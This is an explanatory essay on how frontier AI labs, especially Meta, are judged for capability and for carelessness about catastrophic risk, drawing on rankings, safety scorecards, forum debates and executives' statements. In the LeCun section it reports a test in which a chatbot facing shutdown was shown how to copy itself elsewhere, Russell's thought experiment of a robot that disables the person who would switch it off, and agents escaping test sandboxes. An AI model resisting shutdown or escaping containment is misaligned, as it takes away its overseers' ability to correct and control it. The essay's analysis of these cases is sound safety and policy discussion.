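# The reputations of frontier AI labs for capability and for carelessness about risk

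## What it means to call an AI lab capable or careless

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit within one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts only "a handful" worldwide. Each lab has a reputation among people who worry about AI, made up of beliefs that many of them share, often without having checked the evidence themselves. Some of these beliefs are about capability, meaning how able the lab is to build models at or near the leading edge. Others are about carelessness, meaning the lab's readiness to accept or ignore serious risks that it could reduce.

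Such beliefs are strongest in the AI safety community, a loose group of researchers, forum writers, funders and campaigners concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In the early 2020s, their standard example of a careless lab was Facebook AI Research, the research arm of what is now Meta. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made remarks about the lab that were often repeated. Meta's models and safety documents have changed a lot since then.

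In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most capable models. In mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). In October Meta released what it calls "a frontier model" (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Elon Musk has merged his lab, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). Chinese labs were further behind. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in late October, the leader scored 58, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the top models from DeepSeek and Z.ai each scored 32.

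### Behind, unskilled or unconcerned

People who call a lab bad often conflate three claims: that it is behind, that it lacks the skill to make its models safe, and that it does not care to make them safe. The right response depends on which claim is true. If a lab is merely behind, outsiders can wait and watch. If it lacks skill, shared methods and outside experts might help. Those would do little if its managers are not interested in safety, and public pressure or law is more likely to work.

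Whether a lab is behind is the easiest of these to check, but the answer also becomes outdated fastest. Test scores, release dates and the inputs to future models all bear on it directly. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks companies on model quality, data, computing power, talent and how far they have automated their own research. Google's ranking changed quickly in autumn 2026. At the start of September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's flagship, due in June, had still not appeared and that its best available model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among labs, behind Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported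 that Google had the top model on the same index by October 28. Three weeks later it was third.

The choice of yardstick matters too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Epoch AI's index of model capability has Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models tied, where Artificial Analysis puts Anthropic ahead. Price changes the picture again. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the labs offering the best available trade-off between score and cost are OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with Google absent. And the distance between the leader and the best open-weights model was 3 points on the old version of the index and 12 on the new one, as Artificial Analysis found. (Open weights means releasing a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, which nobody can undo. Moonshot had yet to release the weights of the model in that comparison.)

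Judging a lab by its public models also underestimates its capability. OpenAI measures how badly its models predict text, so lower scores are better. Parekh reads the company's chart as showing scores of about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI has not released. If those readings are right, the improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model is larger than the improvement between the last two flagships. These scores can't be compared with those of other labs, because each lab measures this on its own data.

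A lack of skill shows up in safety work that a lab attempted and got wrong. Its staff might test a model for dangerous abilities and miss them because they don't know how to draw them out, or spend months on a safeguard that an outsider gets around in an afternoon. There is also some evidence of skill in this kind of work. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which credits Anthropic with strong technique in drawing out its models' capacity for scheming and autonomous research.

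But the same experts gave no company better than a C- for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe, and most got a D or worse. They judged even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". If they are right, nobody yet knows how to make very advanced systems safe, and every lab lacks the skill. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a lab does as well as present methods allow.

Indifference is harder to establish, since outsiders cannot inspect an executive's motives. The best evidence is probably whether a company takes steps that require a decision and some staff time but little science, such as publishing a safety framework and safety reports. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A safety report, also called a system card or model card, accompanies a particular model and gives its test results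 and safeguards. Any company that can train a frontier model can write both. Yet as of early June 2026, by the Future of Life Institute's account, DeepSeek, Z.ai, the Chinese company Alibaba and the French company Mistral had not published a full framework. xAI had published one, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

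Meta's case is different because it involves a deliberate choice. The reviewers thought its written policy on whistleblowers was reasonable, but they marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Lack of skill doesn't explain that choice, and neither does lack of money, since *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at $145 billion.

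A lab that seems not to care about risk may have an innocent explanation. Its models may be too weak to need much testing, which is a fair defence for a lab well below the frontier, but only until it catches up. Or its leaders may sincerely think the danger is small. The index describes Mistral's leadership as consistently downplaying frontier risk, which could just as easily reflect conviction as convenience. The public runs the same risk either way, but new evidence might change the mind of a leader who doubts the danger, while it would not sway one who already accepts the danger and goes ahead.

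Labs that rank higher on capability do not always rank higher on safety. In July 2026 xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the capability index, against 51 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). That same month the Future of Life Institute moved xAI down from fourth place to seventh on safety and Meta up from sixth to fourth.

### Why the two have to be read together

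A reckless lab does little harm if it cannot build anything dangerous, but a very capable lab can do a great deal of harm even if it is fairly careful. As a toy calculation, suppose that the risk a lab adds to the world is the chance that it reaches some dangerous level of capability, multiplied by the chance that it then mishandles that capability. The numbers below are invented and do not describe any actual company.

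| Illustrative lab | Chance of reaching dangerous capability | Chance of mishandling it | Risk added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless laggard | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Careful leader | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Careless laggard after catching up | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

At first the careful leader adds nearly twice as much risk as the careless laggard, even though the laggard is five times as likely to mishandle what it builds. Judging the labs by carelessness alone would identify the wrong one as the greater risk. Later the laggard becomes more capable but no more careful, and it then adds more than three times as much risk as the leader. Since 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, the two add equal risk when the laggard's chance of reaching dangerous capability is 0.18, a fifth of the leader's. Above that point the laggard adds more risk, even if it is still far less capable.

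Labs that really were behind have caught up quickly. Until June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index as it then stood. Six weeks later six labs did, including Meta and xAI, as Artificial Analysis reported. A general index is a poor measure of danger. Cybersecurity tasks are a closer one, and Forlini notes that another testing firm, Vals, ranked Meta's October model first on them. Gaps can also reopen. By the end of the year Parekh was calling the frontier a two-horse race, and so was Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. Because capability, the first column in the calculation, sometimes changes within weeks, a judgement about a lab's risk has to be updated when it does.

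The arithmetic leaves out at least two things. First, it treats each lab's numbers as independent, when a rival catching up may push the leader to hurry. If that pressure raised the leader's chance of mishandling from 0.1 to 0.2, its risk would double to 0.18, and some of the blame would lie with the rival. Such pressure is plausible. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines, and that some had made their restraint conditional on what competitors do.

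Open weights are the other omission. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards later or switch the model off. Once it has released the weights, "mishandling" covers whatever anyone who downloads them does with them, so the lab's own care after release makes little difference. The danger is limited for now mostly because open models are less capable. In late October the best downloadable models were 26 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

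### Who acts on these reputations

Job seekers care about these reputations, or at least the labs believe they do. According to a December 2026 Fortune headline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down. The tactic makes sense only if he expects the reasons to embarrass the rivals. As the toy calculation suggests, choosing an employer is awkward for a researcher who worries about catastrophe, because joining a careful leading lab may make that lab safer but may also speed it up.

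Funders have to guess which labs most need outside scrutiny, and which would adopt a new safety method if a grant paid to develop it. A wrong guess about whether a lab lacks skill or interest wastes the money, because a better method is of no use to a company that won't take the time to apply it.

Labs take one another's reputations into account when they consider slowing down. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described an industry that seemed to be easing off without any formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a standards body to test them. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, repeated that he rejects a coordinated slowdown. Forlini uses the game-theory idea of the weakest link to explain why one refusal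 might be enough to undo a slowdown. If every lab but Meta held back, Meta would keep advancing, and the others would have to speed up again or let it pass them.

That argument depends on how capable the holdout is. The leaders can slow down for months and keep their lead if the lab that refuses is a year behind, but not if it is a few weeks behind. So Meta's refusal mattered more in October than it would have in the spring, even though Zuckerberg's attitude hadn't changed. A lab's claims that its competitors are reckless also deserve suspicion, because a lab that wants to go fast can use them as an excuse.

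Lawmakers need to know which of the three claims is true, since each suggests a different law. If one or two companies are careless and the rest are sound, disclosure rules and penalties for the worst conduct might be enough. If no company has the skill to control what it is about to build, good intentions offer little protection, and a government may want the power to stop every company. Recent American proposals lean towards the more pessimistic view. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for labs, and that a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that can train more powerful successors. They also argue that some in the AI safety community have given up on policy too soon.

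All these people draw on much the same evidence: arguments on forums, leaders' promises and staff accounts, test results, the labs' safety documents, scorecards, incidents, and audits or official inquiries. Much of it comes from the labs themselves. The Future of Life Institute's graders, for instance, used public material, including the companies' model cards, and the companies' answers to a survey from the institute. An auditor with access, or an official who can demand documents, may see what a lab did not choose to show.

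## How Meta's research lab came to be seen as careless

Yudkowsky's best-known remarks about Facebook AI Research come from a chat in 2021 and an essay in 2022. He made them as part of a wider argument about what happens as a dangerous technology spreads, and they contain very little evidence about the lab itself.

### The lab as an example

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions online from anonymous invited guests about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. In the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he predicted that DeepMind would build AGI first and another developer would follow about a year later. If the second developer was Anthropic, he could "maybe" imagine it also declining to run AGI at full power. Within roughly two more years, AGI would start to reach "Facebook AI Research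 and home hobbyists and intelligence agencies", and he could not see how the world would survive that.

He gave no facts about Facebook's lab there. He listed it beside hobbyists and spies, which suggests that he was using it to show how far the technology would have spread by then.

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), on the website of his research institute, MIRI, does give a reason. He writes that some organisations with many researchers and a lot of computing power have leaders who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". Facebook AI Research is his only example, and he neither names a leader nor quotes one. He then repeatedly uses the lab as a sort of deadline. To readers who suggest using AI only for some harmless purpose, he answers that this won't stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

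The argument behind that line runs roughly as follows:

1. A leading lab becomes able to build an AI that could kill everyone, and holds back.
2. Other groups catch up, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. In the essay, five more groups have the same ability two years later.
3. The leader can't stop them in the meantime. A weak AI is no help, and making a powerful one safe takes longer than the others need to catch up.
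4. At least one of the followers goes ahead, and everybody dies.

Most of this would hold for any follower, because how widely chips and ideas spread and how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe don't depend on Meta. Meta's money and staff do affect how quickly it could catch up, and its leaders' attitudes affect whether it would go ahead. But Yudkowsky's figures for the catch-up time range from three months to three years, so "six months" looks like a round number for a strong follower rather than an estimate of Meta's position. He also says that if somebody stopped Facebook AI Research, "some eager open-source collaborative" would destroy the world a year later instead.

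Meta's carelessness matters more if the other labs are careful. As an illustration, if each of the essay's five followers independently had a 20% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If Meta were certain to go ahead, that chance would rise to 100%. If each follower had only a 2% chance, Meta's certainty would raise the total from about 10% to 100%. So somebody who trusts the other labs has good reason to investigate Meta closely, while somebody as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could reach the same conclusion with almost any other lab in Meta's place. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, since a near miss at one lab might frighten the others, and a law could bind all of them.

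### What LeCun believes

Yudkowsky presumably had Yann LeCun in mind. LeCun founded the lab and was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2022. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, for his work on deep learning. He has been disdainful, in 2023 calling the idea that a superintelligent AI would escape human control "preposterously ridiculous", as Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reported. The next year he told the Wall Street Journal that the supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

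But he does discuss safety. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out his main argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that people expect clever machines to seek power because intelligence helped individuals dominate among our primate ancestors. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through natural selection and doesn't need one. They think that even among animals, the urge to dominate follows testosterone more closely than intelligence. Orangutans, for example, are very clever but live mostly alone. LeCun and Zador do accept other dangers, including AI weapons, lost jobs and failures in systems that lives depend on.

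The usual objection is that a machine needs only a goal, not an instinct, to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this to LeCun that same year in a public thread, which a forum user preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a chance q that a person switches the robot off before the coffee arrives, the robot's expected reward is 1 − q if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it disables them first. The robot therefore does better by disabling the person, however small q is, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

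LeCun replied that nobody sensible would build the robot that way. In the same notation, designers would add a penalty, c, for disabling a person. The robot would then expect 1 − c from disabling someone, and would leave people alone whenever c was larger than q. He compared leaving out such terms to building cars without brakes. If designers missed something, they could add it later, and he thought machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. He argued that societies already manage a harder version of the problem with the laws that govern companies. If these measures failed, he said, a machine built only to neutralise a rogue AI would beat it, given similar computing power.

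The algebra is consistent with both of their positions. They disagree about whether designers can foresee every harmful shortcut, since the robot's objective won't discourage any shortcut they forget to penalise. LeCun wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that people could teach a machine to behave without listing every rule. He also suggested that other AI systems could help to set the objectives of very capable ones. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, was not reassured. He pointed out that AI systems that learn to judge others tend to be biased, and that training against a fixed judge goes wrong.

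In the debate, LeCun cited Facebook as an example of quick correction, saying the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell answered that this supported his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. This part of the exchange bears most directly on the company's conduct, because Facebook corrected its objective only after using the wrong one on the public.

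Later experiments have not settled the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examined a test from which Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner of the award, had concluded that chatbots "want to survive like we do". The researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs, then given it an email that announced its shutdown and explained how it might copy itself to another server. LeCun could fairly object that the researchers had nearly scripted the escape. Russell could reply that they had given the chatbot a goal but no survival instinct, as in his coffee example.

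LeCun also has a safety proposal. The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces slides from an MIT talk in which he argued that "objective-driven" AI would be safe and steerable. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he explained that such a system would learn a model of the world, remember, and plan its actions to fulfil an objective. If he is right, safety engineering for these systems might resemble that for aircraft or self-driving cars.

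But Meta was releasing large language models, which don't work this way, so the safety case LeCun cared most about never covered his employer's products. He considers these models a dead end, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta to build his alternative at a startup, AMI Labs. His safety argument for language models is simpler. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, which Park Ji-eun (2026) covered for the Korean outlet iNews24, he said that developers can adjust them not to give dangerous answers. He added that today's AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That is a large exception, because labs need both to build the next model.

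### Doubt and carelessness

Someone who sincerely doubts a risk may still be careless in effect, depending on how sure he is and what he does in case he is wrong. Bengio suggested in 2019 that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of giving machines the right values, and that Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, a 0.1% chance of it would mean about 8 million expected deaths among people now alive. Few would call an engineer careful if he accepted that risk without a very good reason. But the figure was Bengio's guess, and LeCun may have had a much smaller risk in mind.

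LeCun argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in 2023, again citing corporate law as a way to control entities more capable than a single human. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, preserved the exchange in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023). He called LeCun's position "Obvious Nonsense" and accused him of acting in bad faith. He said he wouldn't have bothered with the post if LeCun had not been Meta's chief AI scientist. Several commenters also connected LeCun to the company, and brought up the harm done by Facebook's recommendation system.

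Another commenter read LeCun more generously. LeCun had written that at worst nobody would find a good way to make advanced AI systems safe, "and we won't deploy them". The commenter took this to mean that people would see the threat coming and stop, not that there was no threat. Anyone counting on people to stop ought to support tests that would reveal the danger and institutions able to act on the results. It seems more useful to judge Meta, too, by whether it ran such tests and whether anyone there had the authority to halt a release. What its chief scientist thought of Yudkowsky matters less, because LeCun's opinions are at best indirect evidence about either.

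Some of Mowshowitz's readers explained LeCun's opinions by his salary. That explanation looks weaker now that he has left Meta and is, if anything, more dismissive. In Forlini's interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he called Anthropic's Amodei "deluded" and said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He still chairs an AI company, but people with no such stake have shared some of his doubts. Sarah Myers West, who ran a nonprofit critical of the industry, said of the extinction warnings that "a lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023).

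LeCun is willing to call other labs careless. He told Forlini that recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments were "totally preventable", and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. So he and Yudkowsky agree that some labs are negligent but disagree about how bad the consequences could be.

### The dispute over open weights

Meta's practice of releasing model weights gave its critics more concrete grounds for complaint than LeCun's tone did. In May 2022 the company shared OPT, a language model the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, and it later released the Llama models.

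Yudkowsky considered this about the worst thing a lab could do with a result. In the 2021 chat he ranked forms of publication by how much they shorten the time left before AGI. Keeping a result inside the lab shortens that time least, followed by announcing the result, publishing a paper on how to reproduce it, releasing the code, and, worst of all, releasing the model itself. At that time, though, his harshest criticism about openness was of OpenAI, whose founding idea sounded to him like "the worst possible strategy".

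Amodei made a narrower point to the US Congress in 2023, that once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use the model or take it back. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun attacked him over this in November 2026. LeCun objected to Amodei's motive, saying that he exaggerated the danger so that governments would outlaw open models and he would "stay in control". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press. Anthropic says it never sought a ban. It has a commercial interest in the question because it sells access to closed models, but Amodei's technical point is true regardless of that interest.

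People can accept that point and still argue for openness. Outsiders who have a model's weights can study it in ways its maker may not allow or may not have thought of. They can also check the maker's claims and build on the model without anyone's permission. Without open weights, a few companies would decide who gets to use the technology and on what terms.

Delaying a release by six months may make users wait for nothing, but a lab that releases a model and then learns that it helps people make weapons has no remedy. Waiting is therefore most worthwhile for a very capable model that few people have tested, and least worthwhile for one whose abilities are already available elsewhere. OPT was the second kind, since it did not quite match GPT-3, which was two years older. It's hard to see its release as reckless in itself, though it may have encouraged other labs to expect the same of stronger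 models.

Safety researchers disagreed about open release. In a 2024 forum discussion, one argued that it was "not clearly bad right now". Another thought that publishing the larger Llama 3 model was probably good if Meta had a sound overall policy and wasn't setting a bad precedent.

The researcher who defended open release also denied that Meta released everything. The company had withheld many of its image and video models because people might use them to make deepfakes. Zuckerberg had said that Meta would look at what problems it and others observed, and which it could mitigate, before deciding whether to open a model. So Meta was weighing harms against benefits in at least some cases. This is weaker evidence that it took catastrophic risks seriously, because deepfakes are a familiar harm that would embarrass a social media company almost immediately, whereas a lab could underrate the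 danger of an AI-assisted weapon for years without facing consequences. Meta's move to closed models in 2026 has also made open release a poor guide to how it treats its best models now.

### What machine learning researchers thought in 2019

Distrust of Facebook was common among AI researchers before OPT or *AGI Ruin* appeared. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Each respondent rated how much they would trust each of five randomly chosen organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Around 100 to 130 people rated each company. The team compared the answers with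 those of 2,000 American adults to similar questions in 2018.

| Company | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.50 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | – |
| Baidu | 0.50 | – |

Facebook came last among the American companies in both groups, and the gap is too wide to be sampling error. Its social media business probably explains much of the gap. The survey asked about Facebook without mentioning its research lab, and few members of the public would have had an opinion of the lab. Researchers gave Google and DeepMind, the lab it owned, almost the same score, so respondents may not have distinguished much between a lab and its parent company.

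Americans rated the other four big companies 1.22 on average, 0.44 above Facebook. Researchers rated the same four 1.18, or 0.60 above Facebook. If the public's gap reflects Facebook's general bad name, that name could account for nearly three quarters of the gap among researchers. This estimate is rough, because the two surveys differed in wording and date, and researchers may have reached a similar score for reasons of their own.

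The scores are also not a judgment about catastrophic risk, because the question was about the public interest in general. For many respondents, that would have included privacy and political manipulation. Only 15% said they were very familiar with AI safety.

In the same survey, only 22% of respondents said that researchers must share a trained model every time, compared with 84% for a high-level description of the methods. Another 31% said that researchers would need a very strong reason to withhold the model, so 53% leaned firmly towards release. Most respondents (59%) also supported reviewing work for possible harm before publication. Sharing a model was therefore normal by the standards of 2019, and it would have been more reasonable to object to sharing one without such a review.

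The scores may no longer hold. Facebook has since changed its name, LeCun has left, and OpenAI, the company researchers trusted most, was little known to the public at the time. To find out whether Meta's standing has improved, someone would have to put the same question to a similar sample again. A February 2026 poll of 59 prominent people in AI safety and related fields doesn't help, because it covered the likelihood of catastrophe, the arrival of AGI and the best use of resources, not trust in particular companies.

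### How the judgement spread

Many people in the AI safety community heard from one another that Meta was careless. In 2022 a newcomer to the subject posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The newcomer asked why the movement sent people to work at OpenAI and DeepMind if AI was so dangerous. Friends had explained that less careful groups were not far behind, and the newcomer deferred to them on AI almost completely ("99%"). Meta, Microsoft and Chinese groups had each been named as examples at least three times. Then Meta released BlenderBot, a chatbot so poor that the newcomer wondered whether the company really was close behind.

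The people who replied argued mainly about capability. One pointed to OPT and put Meta six months behind DeepMind. Another put it about two years behind, and thought that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google were themselves responsible for the race. Neither estimate, even if correct, would show whether Meta was careless, and neither would BlenderBot. The newcomer had taken Meta's carelessness on trust. If the friends had all got the idea from *AGI Ruin*, hearing it repeated three times added little evidence.

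Believing that Meta was reckless and close behind was also convenient, because it made working at OpenAI or DeepMind look like a way to protect the world. The belief could still be true, but people tend to check convenient beliefs less carefully. Favourable reputations may be no better founded. In the 2024 forum discussion, a safety researcher observed that people who worry about catastrophe often have "a pretty shallow understanding" of how Anthropic differs from OpenAI.

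Polling the community would be a weak check. When the organisers of the February 2026 poll published their results, a critic complained that they had invited people largely from one intellectual circle, recommended memos by its prominent members, and then presented the answers as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the circle accounted for about 30% of thinking on the subject. One organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, but said many had thought about the questions long before and had probably answered before reading the memos.

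Poll results can depend heavily on who is asked. In the 2026 poll, respondents estimated the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of answers to a comparable question ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differed and AI advanced a great deal between the two polls, but the 2026 poll also drew on people who had chosen to work on AI risk. A similar poll about which labs are careless would probably depend more on whether respondents had read Yudkowsky than on how Meta had behaved.

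## What leaders promise and what staff report

Most of the people who argued about Meta on forums had never worked there. Executives and employees know much more about what happens inside a lab, but they have jobs, shares and friendships that depend on what they say about it. Their testimony is most credible when they stand to lose something by giving it or when outsiders can check it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

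Suppose a man selling a used car says that it runs well. Saying this costs him nothing, and he would say the same if the engine were about to fail. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Now suppose he also offers to pay for any repairs in the first year, and buyers will pay $800 more for a car with that guarantee. If the car is sound, he expects to spend $100 on repairs, so he gains $700 by making the offer. If the car is bad, he expects to spend $1,500, so he loses $700. The guarantee is therefore what economists call a costly signal, and a buyer can infer from it that the car is probably sound.

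It works because it costs the owner of a bad car more than the owner of a good one. If the seller instead burned $500 in front of the buyer, he would lose the same amount whether his car was good or bad, so the buyer would learn little.

An AI lab's action is stronger evidence that the lab is careful if a careless lab would have been less likely to do the same. Suppose someone thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. If a careful lab would take some step 60% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time, seeing the step should raise that person's confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the step also brings good publicity, so that a careless lab would take it 50% of the time, their confidence should rise only to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to what two chief executives did in autumn 2026.

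### Zuckerberg's refusal

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He wanted labs to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Third, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other labs did.

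OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* But endorsing a plan that needs everyone's agreement committed them to nothing until everyone agreed. Much the same is true of Amodei's call for coordination. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to go public. A slowdown that binds all labs equally keeps the leader in front, and Amodei himself wrote that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

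Zuckerberg replied on X a few days later that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and can act on its own, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse assistant by several months to make it safe and secure, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

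That delay probably cost Meta little relative to its spending. The assistant reached the top of Apple's App Store after its release in September, and Forlini says the paid versions cost $20 or $100 a month. If Meta had gone without a million $20 subscriptions for three months, it would have lost $60 million, or about 0.04% of its planned capital spending for the year. The greater danger was that a competitor would release a similar product first, but OpenAI announced its rival product only after Muse was out.

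A careless lab might well have delayed the release too. A security flaw in a personal assistant would embarrass Meta immediately, as deepfakes would, so the company had reason to avoid one whatever it thought about catastrophic risk. Companies also postpone products that don't work yet, and outsiders have only Zuckerberg's word that safety was the reason. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily slow the training of better models, and Meta released its first frontier models in October.

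Zuckerberg said that labs face "significant liability" for harm, and later that month he argued that customer demand also pushes them to make their products safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Both incentives are real, but they are weakest for the worst outcomes. A company worth $2 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. Customers mainly want a product that is safe for them, and they have less reason to pay to protect strangers from what other customers do with it.

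Many people who work at the labs also doubt that a company can easily slow down alone. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they included Meta staff. One was Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had named chief scientist of its new AI division in 2025. He wrote that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic also signed, so signing was not especially brave, but Zhao's support suggests that the disdain Yudkowsky complained of in 2022 is no longer universal among Meta's senior scientists.

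Zuckerberg also argued that labs should devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. Saying this requires little sacrifice from Meta, because its business is serving billions of people. An audited figure for how Meta divides its computing power would be more convincing, since a lab racing in secret couldn't safely publish one.

### Amodei's six weeks

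On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company wanted time to make the model better aligned and its weights harder to steal, and that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

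The world gains much less time than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The main reason the gain is so small is probably that Anthropic's staff can continue their other research during the six weeks and use any better methods they find when training starts.

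In the same announcement, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to this while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies again to every new model. So far, Anthropic has adopted it only "as an experiment". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would like the law to require 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

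Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scornful of the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He now thought slowing to 85 was a more accurate comparison. He supposed that Anthropic might need six more generations of its model before AI becomes far more dangerous. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

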